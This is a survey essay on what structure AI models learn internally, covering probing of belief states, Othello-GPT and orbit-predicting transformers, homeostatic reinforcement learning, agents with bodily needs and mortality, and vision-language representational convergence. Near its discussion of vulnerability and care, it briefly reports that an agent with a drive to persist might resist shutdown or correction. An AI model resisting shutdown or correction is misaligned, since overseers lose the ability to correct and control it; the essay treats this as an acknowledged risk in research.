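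*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moves closer to ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. A linear regression on its activations recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5% for random guessing. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, reached an R² of 0.41 and 52% accuracy on the same documents. Most of the result therefore seems to come from recognising the eight directions, and a smaller part from having learned how they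 follow one another.

Hidden states are harder to find in models trained on real text, because nobody knows what the hidden states of real text are. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B model for groups of features that form a triangle or similar shape, as beliefs about three or more hidden states would. In five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted upcoming words better than any single feature did. None of three random groups passed that test. Levinson also tried steering the model with one of the five groups, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Steering with this group scored 0.42 for producing the intended kind of text, against 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. The evidence is suggestive at best, as Levinson acknowledges.

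Pretrained models don't always update their beliefs as an ideal Bayesian observer would. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested such models on long sequences of random numbers and found that their predictions settled much faster than the observer's.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

Board games offer a middle ground, because the hidden state is complicated but always known. In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the moves before it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The model, Othello-GPT, was not given the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared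 with 93% before training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one of them from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

To find out whether the network represented the board, the team used probes, which are small separate models that learn to predict something from another network's activations. Here, they predicted the contents of each square. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while probes on an untrained copy of the network got about 26% wrong. Even 26% is much better than guessing, because the activations of any network that processes the moves contain some information about them. The trained network's result should therefore be compared with the untrained network's rather than with guessing.

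An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Similarly, someone who knew a postwoman's route could work out which red front doors she passes, even though she delivers by house number. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself rather than read it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about Othello-GPT, because the successful probes were nonlinear and might have computed the board state from traces of the moves.

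Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones. The intervention cut this to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it cut the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on its representation of the board.

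*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely settled the worry that a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. Linear probes are too simple to do that, but they had reached only about 75% accuracy when trained to label discs as black or white. The network instead represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe trained on those labels reached 99.6%. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc, and left an average of 0.10 errors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven other language models trained on Othello.

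Nanda and colleagues later noticed that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing the board. It may be using shortcuts, since an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Attempts to reverse-engineer the model suggest that it computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. But the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves rises gradually during a game and reaches 7.1% near the end. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the model uses the legality information that their probes find.

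The choice of training games also matters. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced some of a model's moves with other legal ones and let it play on. The model trained on random games still produced almost perfectly legal games, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship model learned from far fewer games, roughly 110,000 against 20 million, so the strategic play in those games may not be the only reason it failed.

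Maps of the real world are harder to test in this way. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave names of places and events to Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations at the last token of each name, and the predicted coordinates formed a recognisable world map. Such a map could help a model predict text, because what people write about Lyon and Geneva depends partly on where the cities are. The red doors are a problem here too, and showing how far a model relies on the map when it writes would take interventions like those on Othello-GPT.

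### Kepler without Newton

A model can also predict very well without the structure a scientist would hope to find. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999.

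The test was to train the model a little further on a new task and see how it extrapolated. The kinds of answer that a learner favours when it has little data are called its inductive bias. A model that already used something like Newton's law should need only a few examples of gravitational forces to predict the rest. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model's predictions elsewhere were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

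m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the orbits gave the transformer almost no information about one of the two masses in the formula. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit when the sun is far heavier and the simulation leaves out the pull between planets. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass, and the model still did badly. It also failed on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move.

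In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of the true positions from its vectors had an R² of 0.86, which is probably too crude for computing distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not compound.

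With these changes, a model given 100 earlier positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. The R² for the force reached 0.999 only when the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, and the R² for the ellipse then fell to about 0.9. The model with the longer input also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting Kepler's ellipses was therefore the better way to predict orbits, and using forces became better only when the model had too few positions to fit an ellipse. The model seems to have learned something about the planets, since their orbits really are ellipses, but ellipses would be little use for predicting the path of a spacecraft between two stars.

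Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, trained models on 100 labelled move sequences, and checked how the models labelled other sequences. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made it worse at telling boards apart on a new task. The pretrained models were especially likely to merge boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to write out the board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

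These results are consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network can rely on a representation of the board to predict moves and still not use it for a new task. But an ideal predictor would not merge two boards just because they allow the same next moves, since those boards will usually allow different moves a few turns later. The models seem to favour distinctions that affect the next token, even though the training objective also rewards those that matter later.

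### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can produce good outputs even when its internal representations are disordered. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured, with one concept split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, with unrelated concepts interfering with each other. For example, a fractured model might add prices with one set of components and ages with another, so repairing its arithmetic for prices would not fix its mistakes with ages.

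Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to keep, and others learned to draw the same pictures through ordinary training. The outputs matched, but the bred networks were much better organised inside. Testing outputs on familiar cases would miss such a difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise argues that two representations can match on all the observed data but differ once somebody intervenes to change part of the system.

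These networks differ greatly from language models. A network that only ever draws one skull gains nothing from having a separate component for the jaw, but a language model uses the same weights for an enormous variety of text, so it should benefit much more from reusable parts. Shai and colleagues present their 2026 results as a reason for optimism, because their transformers kept each hidden process in roughly the same two dimensions whatever the other processes were doing. However, the training data came from five neatly separable processes, and ordinary text may not be so easy to separate. The orbit model, with its different force law for each sample of solar systems, looks more like what Kumar and colleagues predict.

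It is still unclear which picture fits large language models better. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up from November, proposes adding to the loss a second term that rewards regular internal patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. The proposal makes sense only if the usual loss does not reward such patterns enough.

### What the objective leaves unrewarded

A model can learn about something that the text never mentions. The word "rain" never appears in the umbrella diary, but rain affects the entries, so tracking it lowers the loss. Any fact that affects the text gives a model some reason to represent it. But if the umbrella has a wooden handle that never influences what the diarist writes, a model gains nothing by representing the handle, however long the diary is. The feel of turning a stiff key may also leave little trace in text, because people seldom describe it to readers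 who already know it.

Text can also leave open what a hidden cause is. The same diary could come from someone who carries an umbrella for shade on sunny days and leaves it at home in the rain. Swapping "rain" and "sun" in the example doesn't change the probability of any sequence of entries. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, so they expect networks to learn only the smallest set of states that prediction requires. A real corpus narrows the choice a great deal because it also mentions things that distinguish rain from sun, such as puddles and sunburn.

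Other differences matter a great deal in the world the text describes but never change the next word. Strong chess players avoid both illegal moves and terrible ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that training on their games therefore gives a model no way to tell the two apart. A model may still guess correctly by generalising from positions in which somebody played a similar move. Otherwise it would need games by worse players, or a chance to try the move and see the result.

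## What structure bodily needs build inside an agent

An agent with bodily needs has reason to keep track of distinctions that text prediction does not reward, because overlooking one can leave it hungry, cold or damaged. Neuroscientists have a fairly precise theory of how a need could determine what an animal learns. Engineers have built a few artificial agents with needs, but these are far simpler than the language models that researchers have probed, so there is less evidence about the structure inside them.

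### The value of a meal

Older theories of bodily regulation described how the body corrects a deviation, for example by shivering, but not how an animal learns a long series of actions that ends in a meal. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to collect rewards, but it takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, join the two. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, and reward as the fall in drive:

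reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose that the ideal energy level is 100, that drive is the square of the shortfall or excess divided by 100, and that a portion of food adds 20 units of energy.

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is the same each time, but when the animal starts at an energy level of 90, it ends up as far above the ideal as it was below it, so eating brings no reward. An agent that learns from this kind of reward has to track its own energy level as well as the food's location.

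One unmet need can also reduce the value of satisfying another. Drive can be calculated from both energy and water by raising each deviation to the fourth power, adding the results, taking the square root and dividing by 100. For an animal that isn't thirsty, this gives the same numbers as before. If its water level has also fallen to 40, the portion of food that was worth 20 is worth only about 11.5. Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments with the same pattern, in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

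They also prove that collecting reward and keeping the body near its ideal state are the same objective, provided that the agent values later rewards less. Three portions of food take the energy level from 40 to 100 and give rewards of 20, 12 and 4. Without discounting, the total is 36 whether the animal eats now or next week, because it depends only on where the energy level starts and ends. If each hour of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth, eating one portion now and one in each of the next two hours is worth about 34, and starting two hours later is worth about 27.6. Discounting therefore favours the animal that eats promptly and spends less time hungry.

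A need can make an otherwise meaningless signal worth noticing. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, their temperature dropped less and less after the injections. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to normal after the alcohol.

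In homeostatic reinforcement theory, animals use taste and smell to estimate how well a meal will meet their needs, because they can't wait for digestion to find out. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although water satisfied them equally by either route. Saccharin makes the estimate wrong because it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to the brain's dopamine signals, which depend both on taste and on whether the animal is short of sodium.

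### Sofas and berries

"Sofa" and "couch" mean nearly the same thing, but people write "sofa bed" and "couch potato". A text predictor therefore lowers its loss by representing the two words differently. If every writer describes two kinds of berry in the same words, representing the berries differently doesn't lower the loss, even if one kind is poisonous.

A hungry agent has the opposite incentives. It can treat the sofa and the couch alike, since they are equally good to lie on and neither is food, but it benefits from telling the berries apart. Suppose one kind adds 20 units of energy and the other removes 20. At an energy level of 40, eating a safe berry earns a reward of 20 and eating a poisonous one earns −28. If an agent finds both kinds equally often but can't tell them apart, it averages −4 per berry by eating everything, so it would do better to eat none. An agent that can tell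 them apart eats only the safe ones and averages 10 per berry found. At an energy level of 100, either berry would earn −4, so the distinction has no immediate value to a full agent, though it will matter again when the agent gets hungry.

These are incentives, and either system may fail to follow them. The agent can learn to separate the berries only if it can sense some difference, such as the shape of the leaves, and only if it survives its mistakes. Keramati and Gutkin show how an agent might learn to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its ideal level and moved one unit at a time. Each step outwards brought a small punishment, which made the next step outwards less likely, and in a million trials the agent never strayed more than 40 units from the ideal level. This works when the danger builds up gradually, as hunger does, but not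 when the first bite of a berry is fatal.

Text has an advantage here. A field guide to wild plants records what people learned from many fatal mistakes, so neither its readers nor a language model trained on it has to repeat them.

### A classifier with something to lose

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) gave a small network that recognised handwritten digits a need concerning its learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the network's weights. If the rate is too low, a network can't keep up with a changing world, and if it is too high, each new example overwrites earlier learning. The network could change its rate only by "ingesting" digits. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At intervals, the network used recent images to test both its current rate and the rate it would have after ingesting the digit in front of it.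 It ingested the digit if the new rate gave better results.

The researchers made the world unstable by swapping labels, so that all images of a 0 might be labeled "nine" and all images of a 9 "zero". In a stable world, the needful network was slightly less accurate than one with a fixed learning rate. At 500 swaps per pass through the training data, or about one every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the needful network kept improving.

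It is hard to tell how much of this benefit came from the need. Any sensible method of adjusting the learning rate might have helped, and Man and colleagues did not compare their network with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step. They used only two datasets, both of small, simple images. The network also tended to keep its learning rate high after a turbulent period ended, which lowered its accuracy in the calm period that followed.

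Man and colleagues describe the network as vulnerable to its own mistakes, because a misread digit should have an effect the network did not predict. In their published pseudocode, however, the learning rate changes according to the label the network assigns, whether or not that label is right, so a misread digit has the predicted effect. If the experiments ran this way, the benefit probably came from testing learning rates on recent data. The natural comparison would be a network that ran the same tests without having to ingest anything.

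### An agent whose health runs down

The most detailed recent experiment on artificial needs is the one in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, from August 2026. It takes its criteria from theorists who regard language as an activity of living bodies, and an artificial agent has to meet all three:

- Embodiment: a continuing body limits what the agent can perceive and do, and carries the results of its actions forward.
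- Linguistic participation: the agent and a partner change each other's later behaviour through language or other signs.
- Precariousness: the agent's ability to continue can fail, its own actions affect whether it does, and this shapes its later behaviour.

Reachy, the robot whose hunger and thirst have no effect on what it can do, has the first two but only part of the last. The study's simulated agent, the Embodied Mortal Agent, has them all. It starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall, and it dies at zero. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in a polite or businesslike style. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange of favours, refuse but appeal for protection, or refuse in silence. At full health, answering lowers its health by about 1.75 points, appealing without answering lowers it by 0.25, and silence doesn't lower it. Ageing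 removes another 4 points unless the partner chooses to protect the agent. The same events do more damage as health falls.

Some agents had partners who usually gave protection in response to an appeal if it followed a polite request, and in response to an offer of exchange if it followed a businesslike one. Other agents had partners with the opposite habits. Each agent used its own history to estimate how likely a given partner was to respond to each act with protection. It then favoured the act it expected to give it the longest remaining life.

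After 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite habits and applied them to new requests from strangers. Agents whose partners had no consistent habits learned no common preference. When the researchers shuffled which style went with which remembered outcome, the learned preference essentially disappeared. Changing an agent's health also slightly shifted its probabilities for the four acts, and hiding its health from the planner reduced that shift by about 5 percentage points.

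Agents that used what they had learned about style and partner survived about 1.5 encounters longer, or between 5 and 6%, than versions that treated all requests and partners alike. Learning about an individual partner helped more when that partner broke the usual pattern, adding just over three encounters.

To test precariousness, the researchers copied 400 adult agents into three versions of the same future. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the agent suffered damage during each encounter, but the simulation restored its health before the next. In the third, its health never changed. Agents in the last two versions pursued a score that rewarded winning protection and deducted the effort of each act.

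In all three versions, the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. With the reset, it also raised the agent's expected remaining life, measured at the end of the current encounter, by about 0.3 encounters, but this gain was exactly zero when measured at the start of the next encounter. Only the mortal agents lived longer by attending to style and partner. Over a 40-turn continuation, they gained about 1.3 turns in one of the study's two runs and 1.0 in the other. Agents with the reset still earned a higher score by attending to style and partner.

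The zero follows from the design, because no damage can carry over once the simulation has restored the agent's health. The control agents also gained nothing by tracking their health, because their score ignored it. The experiment therefore can't show that mortality builds structure that another objective would not. The more informative result is that agents facing no lasting damage continued to distinguish the two styles and benefit from doing so. But they had all learned the distinction before the split, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents that had never faced death would have learned it equally well.

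The agent started with a ready-made encoder, which turned each request into a vector that captured its style, and with built-in knowledge of how damage worked. During its life, it learned what each style was worth to it. The language it produced was fixed text attached to one of four acts, and its body was a single number, so the results may not carry over to richer language or a body with several needs.

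### Is a need only another reward function?

An agent with a need can look like an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual reward. Keramati and Gutkin's equations turn needs into rewards that a standard learning algorithm can use. *Interoceptive machine framework* does much the same by subtracting a penalty for internal deviations from the task reward, even though it describes the influence of such internal variables as irreducible to external objectives. It also suggests that, with this penalty, success at the task cannot make up for severe internal instability, but it can if the penalty is an ordinary finite one. If the task reward is 50 and the penalty for the resulting deviation is 36, the agent gains 14 overall even with its battery nearly flat. A learning algorithm that receives the same observations and rewards will learn the same things whether the numbers come from a real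 battery or a counter in a video game.

Man and colleagues reply that their network regulates a variable that controls its own ability to make good decisions, with the aim of continuing to operate rather than maximising an arbitrary reward. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) distinguishes mortal agents from those in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent "dies", the simulation restarts and training continues. A mortal agent can reach a state from which it cannot recover, and nobody will restart it. The body-reset experiment relies on the similar idea that an agent is precarious only if damage to it persists.

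These replies identify real differences, but a programmer can build any of them into a game. For instance, a falling counter can weaken the player, and the game can delete itself when the counter reaches zero. The objection seems right as a claim about the mathematics of learning.

A bodily need is separate from the reward signal and provides a standard for judging whether that signal is right. A rat that drinks saccharin all day may collect plenty of reward while it starves, and its reward signal is wrong because its body still requires energy. In a game where points are the whole objective, there is no such standard, so an agent that finds an easy way to score has made no mistake. A designer's intentions can provide a similar standard, but somebody has to notice the cheating and change the reward. Starvation corrects a badly tuned appetite without anyone having to notice, though only over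 generations. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets both the ideal levels and the shape of the drive.

### From vulnerability to care

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* proposes that mortality could lead artificial agents to care about people. A vulnerable agent that plans far ahead should try to keep its options open, because each option it loses makes recovery from a future accident harder. Other agents can open or close those options, so an agent that depends on its neighbours has a reason to keep them healthy, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself.

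The argument depends on the agent needing its neighbours, and a powerful agent might not need people for long. The most direct evidence the paper cites also points to a simpler explanation, that care appeared because someone had written it into the agent's drive. In simulations where two agents both had to regulate their internal states to survive, this vulnerability alone was not enough. An agent that could observe its partner's condition helped only when its own drive included the partner's deviation. In the food example, an agent at 100 gains nothing by giving a portion to a partner at 40, but it gains 20 from the same gift if its drive also counts the partner's hunger.

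The paper acknowledges that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. It suggests that vulnerable agents may still be more open to correction because they share priorities with people, but this is largely speculative.

### World models before words

Animals have far more elaborate internal structure than any of these artificial agents. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, describe five kinds of neural circuit that help animals model the world through action:

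- Navigation circuits track where an animal is and which way it faces. Some of their organisation exists before the animal has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. When rats learn to hold down a lever until a rising tone reaches a target pitch, cells in the same circuits respond to particular pitches much as they respond to places.
- Circuits for handling objects represent possible actions, called affordances. A branch that a monkey can climb offers no such possibility to a cow.
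- Circuits for exploration estimate how much an animal could learn from its surroundings, and raise or lower its alertness and rate of learning accordingly.
- Circuits for bodily regulation infer states such as hunger and fatigue from internal signals and act before a shortage becomes serious. In people, their influence extends from sweating to buying an umbrella.
- Circuits that separate self from world use a copy of each motor command to predict its effects on the senses. The brain can then damp down sensations that the animal caused itself and respond more strongly to the rest.

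Only the circuits for bodily regulation deal with needs directly. Pezzulo and colleagues give them a wide influence, because these circuits supply the animal's own signals of success and failure. But much of the structure in the review comes from movement and from wiring that evolution put in place before the animal learned anything, so hunger and thirst account for only part of an animal's world model.

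Pezzulo and colleagues see the order of learning as the main contrast between living organisms and current AI. A child drops cups and sees some break before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something the child already knows. Robot developers often work in the reverse order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and action. Pezzulo and colleagues say they don't know which features of the biological route are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also accept that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space.

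*Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) tested whether exploration alone can build spatial structure. A simulated agent with no language, reward or needs wandered at random through an empty grid, seeing only a small patch at a time. A network learned to predict the agent's next view from its current view and action. After training, a linear probe could identify the direction the agent was facing from the network's activations 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for an untrained network and 25% for guessing. The similarity between the network's representations of two situations also correlated with how close together they were in the grid, at 0.144 compared with 0.029 for an untrained network.

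Experience of moving therefore added some spatial structure, but not much. Fang argues that physical exploration supplies a geometric basis that text cannot, which is hard to reconcile with the recognisable world map that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered from Llama 2. A failed attempt in a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways may be more revealing. The agent spent less than 3% of its steps outside the room where it started, and the probe never identified the agent's direction correctly more than 30% of the time. A randomly moving agent has no reason to go through a door, but hunger could provide one if the food were in the next room. Needs may therefore shape a world model partly by affecting where the agent goes and what it sees. Curiosity or an assigned task might do this equally well.

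### What competence requires

An agent that is good at enough tasks may have to model its world, whether or not it has bodily needs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as a set of transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. They show that anyone who can set an agent enough goals can work out these probabilities from its choices alone.

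Suppose that shaking a certain tree brings down fruit 30% of the time. The agent either claps or whistles, then shakes the tree ten times. If it clapped, it succeeds by getting fruit at most k times; if it whistled, it succeeds by getting fruit more than k times. When k is 2, whistling is the better bet, with a 62% chance of success. When k is 3, clapping is better, with a 65% chance. A competent agent switches from whistling to clapping when k rises from 2 to 3, which shows that its behaviour reflects a probability of about 0.3.

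For an agent that handles goals of up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error could reach 0.23 for goals of 10 steps but only 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to contain any of this information. In an experiment with a randomly generated world of 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though their agent failed completely at some goals.

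The theorem does not depend on where the goals come from. A rat and a robot without needs would contain equally accurate models if they were equally good at the same wide range of goals. A need matters only through the goals it leads an agent to pursue, and these may be narrow. A sea creature that stays in one place and eats what drifts past could meet its needs with almost no model of the sea. Needs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a world model in this sense.

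In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) makes explicit that the distinctions an agent must keep depend on its goals. To perform well on average across a set of tasks, an agent must keep the distinctions those tasks test, but no theorem can show that it must keep a distinction none of them tests. A forager whose tasks include eating the right berry must tell the berries apart, but a text predictor need not if its corpus never distinguishes them. If the rules sometimes change, as they might between seasons of plenty and scarcity, a competent agent also needs a lasting internal variable that tracks which rules apply. Nayebi compares such variables to basic building blocks of emotion, although an agent without needs would also require them if its tasks changed in this way.

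The general-agents theorem doesn't readily apply to animals that can die. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could explain why animals evolved world models, since an animal that may not get a second attempt must generalise well on the first. But their proof assumes that every state of the world can be reached from every other, and no other state can be reached from death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world, but keeps the assumption about reachability. One could apply the theorem only to the states in which the animal is alive, but it would then leave out actions that could kill the animal, which are the ones it has the most to gain from knowing about.

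Rare dangers cause a related problem. If a step through long grass has a 0.001 chance of disturbing a snake, an agent with δ = 0.1 that handles goals of 101 steps could be wrong about that probability by 0.0047, nearly five times its true value. The error would hardly affect the agent's average success at most goals, but it could matter more than everything the agent knows about fruit trees for an animal that a snakebite would kill.

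Nayebi also proves that two agents that perform almost perfectly on the same tasks, and make no unnecessary distinctions, must make the same distinctions, even if they encode them differently. A text predictor and a hungry forager have different tasks, so the proof gives no reason to expect their distinctions to match overall. They may still agree where their tasks depend on the same fact, such as which side of the hill the river is on.

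## Do language models and vision models arrive at the same structure?

Language models and vision models have different objectives, but researchers can give them the same scenes, as captions for the language model and photographs for the vision model. If both models group the scenes similarly, the grouping probably reflects the scenes and not only the form of the data. In 2024, a group at MIT proposed that such models become more alike as they improve, and several studies in 2026 disputed how similar they are.

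### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on photographs and networks trained on sentences are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. Photographs and sentences are both partial traces of that world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a model that performs many tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, which leaves models fewer ways to differ.

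A mathematical argument makes "statistical model" more precise. In an idealised world, certain learners come to represent how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If leashes appear in 2% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with dogs, the similarity between "dog" and "leash" is

ln(0.20 / 0.02) ≈ 2.3

apart from a constant. Photographs and captions give the same number if every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither loses any information. Real captions do lose information. If writers seldom mention a dog's leash because readers will assume it, text gives a lower number than photographs do. Some sentences also have no picture, and Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech".

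The idea holds fairly well for colour. When colours are arranged by which ones occur near each other, images and text give roughly the same arrangement, and both arrangements resemble the one in human perception.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. For each item, they found the k closest other items in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists:

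alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, V(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the vision model, and L(i) is the corresponding set in the language model. A score of 1 means that every item has the same k nearest neighbours in both models, though the distances to them may differ.

Suppose there are five items, k is 2, and the vision model compares the items mostly by shape while the language model compares them mostly by use.

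| Item | Nearest in vision model | Nearest in language model | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | orange, tennis ball | orange, frying pan | orange | 0.5 |
| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, frying pan | lemon | 0.5 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, orange | orange | 0.5 |
| Racket | frying pan, tennis ball | tennis ball, frying pan | both | 1 |
| Frying pan | racket, orange | lemon, orange | orange | 0.5 |

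The alignment is the average of the last column, 0.6. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average, so this is only 0.1 above chance.

Chance matters less with more items, and Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They set k to 10, so unrelated models would score about 0.01. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with vision models such as DINOv2, which learns from photographs without captions. The highest scores were about 0.16, so the two models shared between one and two of every ten neighbours. They left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

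### Calibrating against chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more similar. Many of these measures rise with the number of values in a model's vectors, even when the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

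Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below the threshold counted as zero. If the threshold is 0.02, an observed score of 0.16 becomes 0.14. If the threshold is 0.4, even an observed score of 0.5 becomes only 0.17.

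Calibration made a large difference to global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA scores and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest-neighbour alignment stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

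### Fifteen million pairs

An item's ten nearest neighbours are a more local group when the set is larger. In a set of 1,024 items, they are the closest 1%, and the neighbours of a photograph of a car may include any vehicle because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, and the alignment between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be another car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model is a caption about the same model of car.

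A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size. But a harder test alone can't explain the drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. The score across modalities held steady when k grew in proportion to the set. At 15 million pairs, though, 1% of the set is 150,000 neighbours, so agreement at that level is about broad categories.

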